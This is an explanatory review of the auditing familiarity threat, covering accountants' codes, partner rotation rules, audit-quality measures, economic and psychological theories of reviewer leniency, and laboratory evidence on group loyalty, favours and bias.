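# Familiarity threat: evidence on whether long closeness softens reviewers' judgment

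## What a familiarity threat is and how softened judgment is measured

A familiarity threat is the risk that a long or close relationship will make someone whose job is to check other people's work too sympathetic to those people, or too trusting of what they produce. The term comes from accounting. Auditors examine a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders, yet they work alongside its finance staff every year, often for a decade or more. Factory inspectors, government bank examiners, stock analysts and scientific peer reviewers are in a similar position, as are safety staff at AI companies who sit with the teams whose systems they evaluate. Auditing is a natural place to start looking for evidence on whether closeness softens judgment, because the profession's codes include the threat and legislators have made rules against it.

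### The definition in the accountants' codes

The current code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) defines a familiarity threat as the risk that a long or close relationship with a client or employing organisation will leave an accountant "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". By IESBA's own count, more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to the code. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) uses almost the same words in its *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026).

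Either a long relationship or a close one can create a familiarity threat. Most of AICPA's examples don't depend on how long the relationship has lasted, such as when a close friend or relative works for the client, or a former partner of the audit firm takes a senior post there. IESBA's version also mentions an employing organisation, so it covers people who check colleagues inside their own company. The definition includes two different failings, since a sympathetic reviewer sees the problem and lets it pass, while an accepting reviewer doesn't look hard enough to see it.

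A familiarity threat calls for care but is not itself a breach. Under both codes, the accountant asks whether a reasonable and informed outsider would still trust the work and, if not, removes the cause, applies a safeguard or gives up the job. The Journal of Accountancy reported in 2018 that AICPA guidance lets an audit firm keep long-serving senior staff on a client if safeguards reduce the threat enough. IESBA also tells firms to consider more than length of service, including how close the individual is to senior management and how often they deal with each other. The threat shrinks if the manager concerned leaves. By those criteria, a reviewer who shares an office with the team they review would pose a high familiarity threat within months.

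IESBA lists five categories of threat in all. The examples here follow AICPA, which puts the last one under a wider heading, undue influence.

| Threat | What bends the judgment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Sympathy or trust that grew out of a relationship | A partner has audited the same company for many years |
| Self-interest | The reviewer's own money, career or other stake | The audit firm relies too heavily on one client's fees |
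| Self-review | Having to judge one's own earlier work, or a colleague's | The auditor did the bookkeeping that the audit now covers |
| Advocacy | Having promoted the client's position | The audit firm promotes the client's shares |
| Intimidation | Pressure, actual or perceived | The client threatens to dismiss the firm |

The AICPA also has categories for adverse interest, as when the auditor and client are suing each other, and management participation, in which the auditor starts making decisions that belong to the client's managers.

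Real cases seldom involve only one type of threat. In an advice column for CPA Australia's magazine, Muldowney answered an accountant who had audited one manufacturer for about 11 years and had come to know its executives very well. Muldowney identified a familiarity threat, and also a self-interest threat if the client had become a key part of the accountant's income. IESBA likewise treats long service on one audit as a source of both. This overlap seriously complicates research because ten years of acquaintance usually come with ten years of fees. Finding that auditors are more lenient in long relationships therefore doesn't show that sympathy or trust is the cause.

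### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

Both codes also distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the reviewer's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. The AICPA warns that independence of mind does not require freedom from every influence, since nobody has that. The accountant has to judge whether an influence creates an unacceptable threat.

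An auditor's actual independence and apparent independence can fail separately. An auditor who goes on holiday with the finance director may still examine the accounts rigorously, but few investors would believe it. Another auditor may have stopped asking hard questions despite having no visible tie to anyone. Lawmakers can reasonably limit long relationships for the sake of appearance alone, since an audit is of little use to investors who distrust it. Familiarity is perhaps the threat that plaintiffs' attorneys raise most often against auditors, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Auditor independence threats and malpractice claims*.

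Long, friendly relationships between auditors and clients make a familiarity threat possible, but they are not evidence that the auditor's judgment has softened. In *The Familiarity Threat and Auditor Independence*, an early survey of finance directors of UK companies, Hussey (1999) found that over 40% of the companies had kept their auditors for more than ten years. About three quarters of the directors described the relationship as professional and amicable, and they valued personal chemistry above any other quality in an auditor. Hussey concluded that the potential for a familiarity threat existed but that its influence might be exaggerated. A questionnaire to the people under audit could hardly settle the matter, because that requires evidence that the auditors' verdicts changed.

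### Current limits on how long an auditor may stay

US lawmakers tightened the limits on individual partners in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 without waiting for such proof. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the details into its auditor independence rule the following year. The lead partner, the accountant in charge of a listed company's audit, must leave after five years and stay away for five. The same limit applies to the concurring partner, a second partner who reviews the audit. Other audit partners may serve seven years and must then sit out two. The audit firm itself may stay indefinitely, which Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) attributed to heavy lobbying by the accounting industry.

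The European Union limits how long both lead partners and audit firms may serve. García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch, in *The interaction effects of firm and partner tenure on audit quality*, set out the EU rules for public interest entities, chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers. A lead partner may serve at most seven years, and member states may choose a shorter limit (Spain chose five). The company must change audit firms after ten years. A member state may extend that to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it engages more than one firm at the same time. IESBA's standard allows a lead partner to serve seven years and then requires five years off.

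The American rotation rule is meant to secure a "fresh look" at the client as well as to break up close relationships. In 2003 answers that PwC (2003) republished, SEC staff gave the fresh look as one reason why a partner who changes audit firms but keeps auditing the same company must still count the earlier years. A new partner may notice what the old one had stopped seeing, even if the old one was never lenient. Any improvement after a change of partner could therefore come from the fresh look or from the end of a close relationship, which complicates studies of mandatory rotation.

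The US SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in May 2026 that the commission was preparing new guidance on auditors' conflicts of interest (Bloomberg Law, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*, 2026).

### Reviewers inside the team

Outside auditors belong to a different firm, but many companies also employ their own reviewers and seat some of them with the people they check. The main argument for this is that the reviewers learn more. A reviewer who arrives at the end sees finished work and whatever documents the team chooses to hand over. One who attends the daily meetings learns of a risky decision while it is still easy to reverse, knows which shortcuts the team took and why, and hears doubts that nobody would put in writing. Staff are also more willing to bring questions to someone they know.

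Companies commonly describe the division of labour with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors issued in its current form in 2020. The first line is the managers and staff who make and deliver the product and manage its risks. The second line is the specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and answers to the board, so that managers do not control what it reports. An embedded reviewer works day to day inside the team under review, typically doing a second-line job within a first-line team.

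That arrangement can create several threats at once. A reviewer who suggests a fix and later assesses it faces a self-review threat. If the team's manager has a say in the reviewer's pay or promotion, the reviewer also faces a self-interest threat. The familiarity threat here is called "going native", in which the reviewer gradually adopts the outlook of the people under review and comes to find their deadlines reasonable and their explanations sufficient. The phrase originally referred to travellers and officials who adopted the customs of the people they lived among. Going native is narrower than capture, in which a checking function ends up serving those it checks, whatever the cause. A reviewer who still thinks the product is unsafe but keeps quiet to protect a bonus has not gone native, though from outside this can look the same as going native.

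### Detecting a problem and reporting it

The same knowledge that makes an embedded reviewer useful may come with a growing reluctance to object, and a simple formula shows how the two can offset each other. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. Written as a product, it is

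chance that a problem is reported = chance of detecting it × chance of reporting it once detected.

Accounting researchers associate the first factor with competence and the second with independence. DeAngelo studied the size of audit firms, but later authors, including García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch, apply the formula to tenure, which is how long one reviewer or firm has checked the same party.

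Suppose a body of work contains 100 problems. A new reviewer does not know where to look and detects only 50% of the problems, but reports 95% of those. Some years later, the same reviewer knows the place well and detects 70% of the problems, but reports only 70% of those. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Out of 100 problems | New reviewer | Same reviewer, years later |
|---|---|---|
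| Detected | 50 | 70 |
| Reported | 47.5 | 49 |
| Detected but not reported | 2.5 | 21 |
| Never detected | 50 | 30 |

The number of problems reported hardly changes, from about 48 to 49, so the harm from the long relationship can't be seen in that number alone. The reviewer now leaves 21 known problems unreported, up from two or three at the start. If the reporting rate had stayed at 95%, the extra experience would have raised the number reported to 66 or 67. It would have dropped to 35 if the reviewer had softened without learning anything.

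The total can therefore stay flat whether judgment has softened a good deal or not at all. In the example, the reporting rate can fall from 95% to about 68% before the later reviewer reports fewer problems than the new one did. Whether the trade is acceptable depends on which problems go unreported, but the formula counts 21 trivial omissions the same as 21 grave ones. It also leaves out false alarms, which a reviewer who knows the work well might raise less often.

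García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch also predict that review should be best in the middle of a relationship, after reviewers' fastest learning and before their judgment has softened much. People learn quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas trust in a client and identification with it take years to build. The prediction assumes that familiarity mainly affects reporting, but it may also reduce detection. The same paper quotes a 1981 warning that long association can bring complacency and less rigorous procedures, and a complacent reviewer detects less. Detection could then rise for some years and later decline.

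### What the outcome measures can miss

Outside a laboratory, researchers almost never know how many problems there were to find. They have to rely on indirect evidence, and each kind of evidence misses different things.

Studies of inspectors mostly count the violations recorded per visit. If the count falls as the same inspector keeps returning, the inspector's judgment may have softened, or the site may have improved, possibly because the inspector taught its managers what to fix. Comparing the count with what a different inspector finds at the same site soon afterwards helps separate these explanations.

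Audit adjustments are corrections that the auditor gets the client to make before it publishes its accounts. They show whether auditors report the errors they find more directly than most measures do, since each one records an error that the auditor raised and got corrected. They do not show the errors that the auditor waived or never found. A client that has learned what its auditor objects to will also need fewer adjustments. The figures are kept in confidential working papers, so only researchers with access to an audit firm or a regulator can use them.

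Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are public and hard to explain away. But a restatement appears only if the company made an error, the auditor let it through, and someone later caught it and forced the correction. Restatement counts therefore combine the chance of making a misstatement with the chance of detecting it, the problem named in the title of *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*. An error that a comfortable auditor keeps overlooking may never enter the data, while a diligent new auditor can prompt a restatement of accounts that its predecessor audited. Rajgopal and colleagues used another public measure, allegations of audit failure in SEC enforcement releases and in lawsuits that courts did not dismiss, but it too covers only failures that someone discovered and thought worth pursuing.

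When researchers have only companies' accounts to work with, they often look for unusual accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that does not correspond to cash received or paid in the period, such as a sale on credit or an allowance for bad debts. Researchers estimate a company's normal accruals with a statistical model and treat the remainder, called "discretionary accruals", as a sign that managers steered the profit figure and the auditor allowed it. This inference is indirect, because an unusual figure may reflect an unusual year and the remainder depends on the model. García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch call the measurement of audit quality controversial, and some of their results changed with the method they used to estimate accruals.

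The last approach compares a reviewer's ratings with later outcomes. For example, it compares a bank examiner's grade with whether the bank failed, an analyst's forecast with the profit the company announced, or a referee's score with how the research fared. This can distinguish informed generosity from bias. A reviewer who knows a borrower well may rate it generously because it deserves the rating, in which case it will repay. If generously rated borrowers default more often than others with the same grade, the generosity was unwarranted. But outcomes take years and depend heavily on luck. The rating can also alter the outcome, since a bank that receives a poor grade may fix its problems, and nobody observes how a rejected project would have turned out.

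Conclusions about audit quality can depend heavily on the measure used. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a 46% deficiency rate in inspections of US audits, which the head of the audit regulator had called unacceptably high, with its own finding that auditors' opinions were extraordinarily accurate. It estimates that the market value lost around material restatements was about 2.5 basis points, or 0.025%, of average annual market value. A high deficiency rate and accurate opinions can coexist because an inspector may fault an auditor for gathering too little evidence about accounts that were correct. A reviewer who has grown too accepting would also gather too little evidence, but this would show in restatements only when the accounts happened to be wrong.

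Even a perfect measure would leave selection bias, the error that arises when long relationships differ from short ones for reasons unrelated to their length. Auditors drop clients they distrust and companies in trouble change auditors, so the relationships that reach a tenth year probably include more than their share of well-run companies. In a plain comparison of old and new relationships, qualities the clients had from the beginning would then look like effects of tenure. A rule that forces a change after a set number of years allows a better comparison, because the reviewer's departure doesn't depend on the state of the accounts.

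## Theories of why closeness would change a reviewer's judgment

An auditor who reports fewer problems after ten years with a client may have grown fond of the finance staff, stopped paying attention, or begun to fear losing the fees. Bringing in a new auditor would remove the first two causes but not the third, because the new auditor would have just as much reason to fear losing the fees. The theories also differ on when a reviewer will be lenient, toward whom, and whether the reviewer will miss problems or notice them and not report them.

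### Identification, liking and favours

According to social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and so favour fellow members. To identify with a group is to see oneself as part of it, so that its successes and failures feel like one's own. A reviewer who identifies with a team will find it harder to believe, and to say, that the team has done something wrong.

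Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that any relationship that builds a common identity between auditor and client compromises independence. They can think of few better ways to build one than moving staff between the two, as happened with the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before both collapsed. But group loyalty may require much less, since psychologists have produced it by sorting strangers into arbitrary groups. Identifying with a team could therefore bias a reviewer's judgment on the first day, even in favour of members the reviewer has never met.

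Liking and trust attach to particular people and usually take longer to develop. Liking makes it unpleasant to report a problem that will get someone into trouble, while trust leads a reviewer to accept a manager's explanation without checking it. A reviewer who has checked a manager's figures forty times and found them right has good reason to spend less time on the forty-first set. But the trust may outlast the conditions that justified it, for instance if the manager comes under new pressure to hit a target. Leniency caused by liking or trust should end when the manager leaves, whereas leniency caused by identification with the team should continue.

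Reciprocity, the tendency to return favours, requires neither a shared identity nor a long acquaintance. Drug companies offer doctors free samples, meals and travel, and Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which such gifts influenced prescribing, although doctors strongly deny it. Favours between a reviewer and a team are usually smaller, such as a quick answer to a tedious question or help with a late report. If reciprocity explains leniency, it should depend on the favours a reviewer has received rather than on how long they have known the team. A reviewer could then be lenient after a single favour from a stranger, but would not become so through ten years of correct but distant dealings.

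### Tirole's model of collusion

Economists have mostly treated a lenient reviewer as someone who has made a deal. The standard model, from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), has three parties: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees more of the agent's work than the principal can and reports on it.

In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The employer can't judge quality in time to base pay on it, and so relies on the engineer's report. If nobody can make secret payments, a fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to lie, and the employer can encourage careful work by cutting the worker's pay for each fault reported.

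Secret payments undo this arrangement. Suppose each reported fault costs the worker 10 and the engineer finds three (the figures are invented). The worker would gain 30 from a clean report, so any bribe below 30 leaves both of them better off. Changing the pay scheme doesn't help, because the two will choose whichever report earns them the most in total and split the gain. The report then no longer depends on the number of faults, and in this extreme case the employer would do better not to hire an engineer. If a later result, such as customer returns, gives a hint of the true quality, the employer can recover some control by tying the engineer's pay to that result.

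Tirole expects that the bribe usually isn't money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French state organisations, an accounting agency and the tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and managers struggled to get information out of them. He also argues that long relationships make such coalitions easier to enforce, and that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

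Collusion resembles reciprocity, but it depends on expected future benefits. A reviewer who leaves next month has little to gain from a deal that the other side will honour next year. Collusion should therefore weaken as a known departure date approaches, while a sense of obligation for past favours need not.

Tirole's engineer sees the faults and hides them, which is a failure of reporting. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal made beforehand, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. The supervisor then has nothing to hide because he never finds the faults. Low detection can therefore result from corruption as well as from honest fatigue.

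### Defending one's own earlier approvals

In Moore and colleagues' "moral seduction" account, professionals such as auditors slant their conclusions under pressures that build up too gradually for them to notice. They regard deliberate corruption as the exception, though they mention one clear case in which US regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide accounting data at Waste Management. The company overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years.

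They illustrate the process with a hypothetical audit. In the first year the client uses an accounting practice that the rules barely permit, and the auditor doesn't demand a change. In the second year the client goes slightly beyond what the rules permit. Objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision, so the auditor ignores it. In the third year the auditor endorses accounts that plainly break the rules, hoping that the client will correct them before the next audit. By the fourth year the auditor and client are covering up the problem together. An investigator arriving then would see collusion, even though nobody had agreed to it at the start.

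Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for the underlying tendency to put more into a course of action because one has already chosen it. Moore and colleagues add two reasons why auditors may be especially prone to it. First, auditors judge figures that the client has prepared, and people are readier to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. Second, objecting has immediate and certain drawbacks, including disappointing people the auditor works with every day, while the penalty for staying silent is distant and may never come, and people facing that choice tend to risk the later penalty.

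This cause doesn't require affection. An auditor who dislikes the client would still have to defend the opinion they signed last year. The account predicts leniency only toward practices the auditor has approved before, and ordinary scrutiny of new kinds of problems. It also implies that changing the lead partner may achieve less than changing the firm, since the new partner inherits the firm's earlier opinions. The paper therefore favours requiring companies to rotate audit firms on a fixed schedule.

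### Fading attention

A reviewer who repeats the same check many times and rarely finds a problem will probably start to look less carefully, because they come to expect a clean result and skim the evidence for confirmation. Repetition also makes the reviewer predictable, so the people under review learn which records the reviewer never opens.

Fading attention is easy to confuse with trust because both can make a reviewer miss more problems over time. But attention can fade even when the reviewer doesn't know the people involved, as when a clerk checks forms from strangers. Giving the reviewer a different task should restore attention even if the people stay the same, while trust in those people would carry over. A reviewer whose only problem is inattention should also still report any problems they notice. The "fresh look" that rotation is supposed to provide mainly addresses inattention.

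### DeAngelo's quasi-rent argument

Money ties fall under the self-interest threat. The best-known argument about them, from a second 1981 paper by DeAngelo, starts from the cost of changing auditors. In the first year, a new auditor spends K learning the client's business, on top of the normal annual cost A. The client bears a switching cost C, such as the staff time needed to compare bids and explain its systems to a new team. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than A in later years without losing the client to a rival.

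Chu, Simunic and colleagues (2014), in *Transaction Costs and Competition among Audit Firms in Local Markets*, set out the model in a form that treats the relationship as continuing indefinitely. With a first-year fee F₁, a fee F in every later year and an interest rate r, the auditor's profit in today's money is

profit = (F₁ − A − K) + (F − A)/r

and the highest later fee that will keep the client from leaving is

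F = A + r(K + C)/(1 + r).

The yearly surplus F − A is called a quasi-rent. Audit firms foresee it when they bid for a new client, and if they compete hard enough, they cut the first-year fee until the expected profit over the whole relationship is zero.

Suppose that A is 100, K is 30, C is 25 and the interest rate is 10%. The auditor charges 80 in the first year and 105 in each later year. It spends 130 in the first year and loses 50, then earns a profit of 5 a year, which has a present value of 50. The client gains nothing by leaving, because a new auditor would charge 80 and switching would cost 25, which also comes to 105. But the auditor would lose its future profits if the client left, which gives the client leverage in a dispute over its accounts.

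The client's leverage comes entirely from the auditor's future earnings. Regulators have worried that auditors will go easy on clients to recover what they lost by discounting their early fees, but Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, point out that a rational firm would ignore money it has already lost. They also question whether the discount exists. Of 34 recent studies, 27 had reported one, but most studies counted only one auditor's fee in a year when two had shared the work. After correcting for this, Barua and colleagues found that companies paid more in the year they changed auditors. This weakens the assumption that auditors bid fiercely for new clients, but it doesn't remove the later surplus, which in Chu and colleagues' account depends on the costs of changing auditors even where competition is weak.

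In the example, the auditor has 50 at stake after both the first year and the twentieth. Quasi-rents of this kind would make an auditor lenient early, and the leniency would then stay constant. They can explain a gradual softening only if the auditor keeps learning things that a rival would have to pay to learn.

DeAngelo also saw an incentive against cheating. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that an auditor who cheats to keep one client risks losing the others if discovered, so their combined quasi-rents act as a bond for good behaviour. An audit firm with 200 clients like the one above would risk about 10,000 to keep 50. If discovery meant losing every client, cheating would pay only if the chance of discovery was below about 0.5%. In *Audit Quality*, Arruñada (2000) builds on this point a general theory in which quasi-rents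 enforce quality so long as the auditor's income comes from many clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) provides some evidence for this theory. It found that auditors of financially troubled companies were more likely to warn of possible failure when the company was one of their larger clients.

An audit firm may have many clients while the partner in charge has few. Moore and colleagues note that a partner's career can depend heavily on one account, and that some auditors hope to work for the client later. An embedded reviewer is in a still weaker position, with one employer, often one team, and no other clients to lose if found to be lenient. If money or career is the cause, leniency should disappear when the people under review have no influence over the reviewer's pay, promotion or next job.

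### The case for long relationships

The opposing theory is that reviewers get better with time because they learn the business. Chu and colleagues list what a new auditor has to learn, including how transactions flow through the company, how its internal controls work, and how able and honest its key staff are. Someone who knows this can recognise a figure that looks normal but is odd for that company. Reviewers should therefore improve most at spotting problems that require knowledge of the company, and lose most of that improvement when they move to an unfamiliar business.

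Simunic and Stein objected in 1986 that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. DeAngelo's model also depends on the cost of learning, so if auditors learn little, the case for keeping them is weaker and they stand to lose less money.

### Predictions that separate the causes

| Cause | Step affected | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Detection and reporting | Can arise on the first day and extends to team members the reviewer has never met |
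| Liking and trust | Liking lowers reporting; trust lowers detection | Grows with contact and ends when the particular person leaves |
| Reciprocity | Mainly reporting | Needs a favour, but not a long relationship |
| Collusion | Reporting, or detection if the deal is not to look | Needs something to trade and weakens before a known departure |
| Commitment to earlier approvals | Mainly reporting | Confined to matters the reviewer has approved before, even for a client the reviewer dislikes |
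| Fading attention | Detection | Occurs between strangers and eases when the task changes |
| Money or career ties | Mainly reporting | Vanish when pay and career are independent of the people under review |
| Learning | Raises detection | Strongest for problems that require local knowledge |

Reviewers' private opinions offer another way to test these theories. A reviewer who bends a report for money or as part of a deal still knows the truth, and should give it in private when rewarded for accuracy. A reviewer who identifies with the team may sincerely believe the lenient version and give it even then. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found the second pattern. The private judgments of people affiliated with an interested party stayed biased despite clear incentives to be objective.

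Several of the causes were present in the Enron audit. Andersen's most senior people overruled recommendations on Enron from the firm's Professional Standards Group, which was responsible for holding its auditors to high standards. By then Andersen had exchanged staff with Enron, approved its accounts and earned substantial fees from it, so theories based on identification, commitment and money would all have predicted that decision.

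## Laboratory experiments on group loyalty, favours and self-interest

Long working relationships combine several possible causes of leniency. In a laboratory, researchers can isolate one cause and randomly assign who is exposed to it. Any difference in judgment beyond chance must then come from that cause.

### Groups formed on trivial grounds

Social identity theory grew out of experiments on how little it takes for people to favour their own group. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) had boys aged 14 and 15 guess how many dots were on a screen, or choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, supposedly because of his answers but in fact at random. The painting version used 48 boys from one Bristol school, according to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice &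 Discrimination*. Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only their group. The boys favoured their own group, even when another choice would have paid the boys more in total.

Lemyre cites more than 20 early experiments that found the effect, and Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, call it relatively reliable, although most participants have been students in rich countries. In meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, the average effect of group membership on cooperation is d = 0.32, or about a third of a standard deviation, so the average person dealing with a fellow member is more cooperative than about 63% of people dealing with an outsider. The effect is smaller (0.19) when one person simply divides the money, and larger (0.42) when each person's payoff depends on what both of them do. A reviewer and a team who need each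 other's help are closer to the second case.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tested 1,850 people from a much broader population than the usual student samples. They formed groups with a colour-identification task, then gave each participant 58 choices between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player gained more. The odds of a generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player was in the same group, so someone who is generous to outsiders 20% of the time would be generous to fellow members about 53% of the time. Favouritism appeared in every country, though its size varied widely. It may have been so strong partly because participants had first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus, which means the groups were not strictly minimal.

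Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of famous social psychology experiments, reports no archival evidence of wrongdoing by Tajfel. It objects to the design because participants who know only each other's group label have little else to go on and may do what they think the experimenter wants. In experiments with 238 people each, Deschrijver and Ramsey's *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (2025) found a similar bias without assigning any groups. A reviewer might therefore come to favour a team by agreeing with it, without feeling part of it.

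People in real organisations don't always favour their own group either. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (2025) compared how members of a mentoring programme treated people from their own centre and another. They played a game in which each player gains by cheating the other, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. About 68% made the same choice whichever centre the other player came from, and the rest split evenly between favouring their own centre and favouring the other.

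In *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration*, Mayer and Kimmerle (2025) used a task closer to checking someone's work than dividing money is. They showed 302 students another person's guess at where a European city lies on a map, along with the painting that person supposedly preferred, which indicated their group. Students could keep the guess or move it. They corrected guesses more often when the guess was further off and when they knew more geography, but the other person's group made no detectable difference. The estimate is fairly precise, with the odds of correcting an outsider's guess somewhere between 14% lower and 7% higher than for a fellow member's.

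Mayer and Kimmerle suspected that participants paid little attention to such labels. Another possible reason is that the other person lost nothing by being corrected, whereas favouritism in the money games gave a fellow member something of value, as a lenient audit or inspection does.

### Small favours

In the best-known favour experiment, from 1971, Dennis Regan told male students at Stanford University that they were taking part in a study of art. During a break, a second student, who was secretly working for Regan, brought some of them a Coca-Cola they hadn't asked for. He later asked the participants to buy raffle tickets, and those who had received the drink bought about twice as many as those who hadn't. Regan had also made the second student seem pleasant to some participants and rude to others. Among those who had accepted the drink, this made little difference to how many tickets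 they bought, which suggests they bought them because they felt indebted.

*The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* (Whatley, Webster and colleagues, 1999) also found, among 166 undergraduates, that a small favour made people more likely to agree to a request. A related technique is to make a request so large that the other person refuses, then make a smaller one, which people tend to grant as if returning a concession. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues first tested it in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975), and a direct replication in 2021 found similarly high rates of agreement. A team could use this technique on a reviewer by asking to skip an entire test, then asking to skip only half of it.

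Regan's students paid for the raffle tickets themselves, but a reviewer who returns a favour harms whoever relies on the review. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) reports an experiment that includes such a third party. It involved 740 undergraduates in Munich, according to the American Economic Association. Some of them chose between two products on behalf of a client, played by another student. In some rounds, one of the producers first gave the chooser a small gift, which carried no information about the product and no prospect of later business.

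Malmendier and Schmidt found that the gift strongly influenced choosers in the giver's favour even though they knew why they had received it. The influence was greatest when a third party bore the cost. Choosers also reacted strongly against a producer who withheld a gift. Disclosing gifts or limiting their size did not effectively reduce their influence. Financial incentives did reduce it, but they backfired when they were available and nobody provided them.

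These results fit reciprocity better than Tirole's account of collusion, since the chooser had nothing further to gain from the producer. They also suggest that rotation would do little about favours, since the producer and the chooser had no history together. Malmendier and Schmidt have published their data and code, so other researchers can check the analysis, but only a new experiment can show whether the result holds elsewhere.

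### Repeated contact and liking

The mere exposure effect is a tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even when the encounters bring no benefit. Robert Zajonc demonstrated it in 1968 by varying how often people saw nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces, then asking for ratings. In *Mere exposure effect*, Bornstein and Craver-Lemley count more than 400 studies published since then.

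However, a meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking rises with exposure, levels off and eventually falls. Bornstein and Craver-Lemley say boredom limits the effect. If contact alone made reviewers lenient, the leniency should appear early and might later fade, but rotation rules are based on the assumption that it builds slowly.

Faces are the most relevant stimuli here, but the evidence on them is less consistent. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, described an experiment in which younger and older adults saw 24 faces varying numbers of times, then rated how much they would like each of those people and 24 new ones. The researchers used methods that had previously produced the effect, but found substantial evidence against any overall influence of repetition.

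An influential 2007 paper claimed that learning more about someone usually makes people like them less. Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025), in *Does learning more about others impact liking them?*, repeated its studies with 801 US undergraduates and found only weak support for this claim. Contact alone therefore looks like a poor predictor of whether a reviewer will grow fond of a team. What the team's members are like and how they treat the reviewer probably matter more.

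### Wrongdoing by someone close

A reviewer's liking for someone matters only if it changes what happens when that person does something wrong. In *Punish or Protect?*, Weidman, Sowden and colleagues (2020) asked people how they would respond if someone close to them, or a stranger, committed offences such as theft or sexual harassment. Across ten studies with 2,847 participants, people expected to protect those close to them more than strangers, and the difference was largest for the most serious offences. Many said they would deal with the offender privately. An embedded reviewer who speaks to a colleague in private and leaves the problem out of the report would be doing much the same. But the participants were predicting their own behaviour in imaginary cases, and the people close to them were friends and family, whom most reviewers never have to judge.

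Belonging to the same group has a less predictable effect than personal closeness. People sometimes judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider, because the member damages the group's reputation. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect. *Effects of Ingroup Identification on Ingroup Favouritism during Fairness Norm Enforcement* describes three experiments on unfair offers of money, with mixed results. In one, white Americans accepted more unfair offers from white players than from black players. In another, people punished unfair members of their own group more severely, especially if they identified strongly with it. In the third, loyalty to the group was unrelated to bias.

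An often-cited 2007 experiment found that people excuse an unfair act more readily when a member of their own minimal group commits it. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, did not reproduce this result, though they found some favouritism within minimal groups. Loyalty may also increase praise more reliably than it reduces criticism. In *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup* (2026), people passed descriptions of two invented groups along a chain. They passed on more of the positive traits when describing their own group, but there was no significant overall difference for negative traits.

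### Paying people for their true estimate

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's 2010 experiments most resemble an audit, because participants had to judge a figure that someone else wanted them to approve. In the second of the three, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The buyer and seller each stated what they thought it was worth, and each one's agent publicly endorsed that figure or suggested another.

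Each agent then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Agents were told to be as impartial as possible, and earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors ($14 million). The two sides' estimates stayed far apart, although they should have converged if agents had knowingly shaded their public figures. The same thing happened in the third experiment, which used another 112 people.

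| Agents' average private valuation | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the buyer | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Working for the seller | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Difference | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |

Both differences are larger than one standard deviation, a large effect for this field. The agents also had little idea how far off they were. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were.

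The second experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of their principal's gains, and some depended on the principal for future business. Private valuations were biased under all three arrangements, so bias did not require a financial stake. The size of the bias did not differ significantly between the arrangements, but with 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

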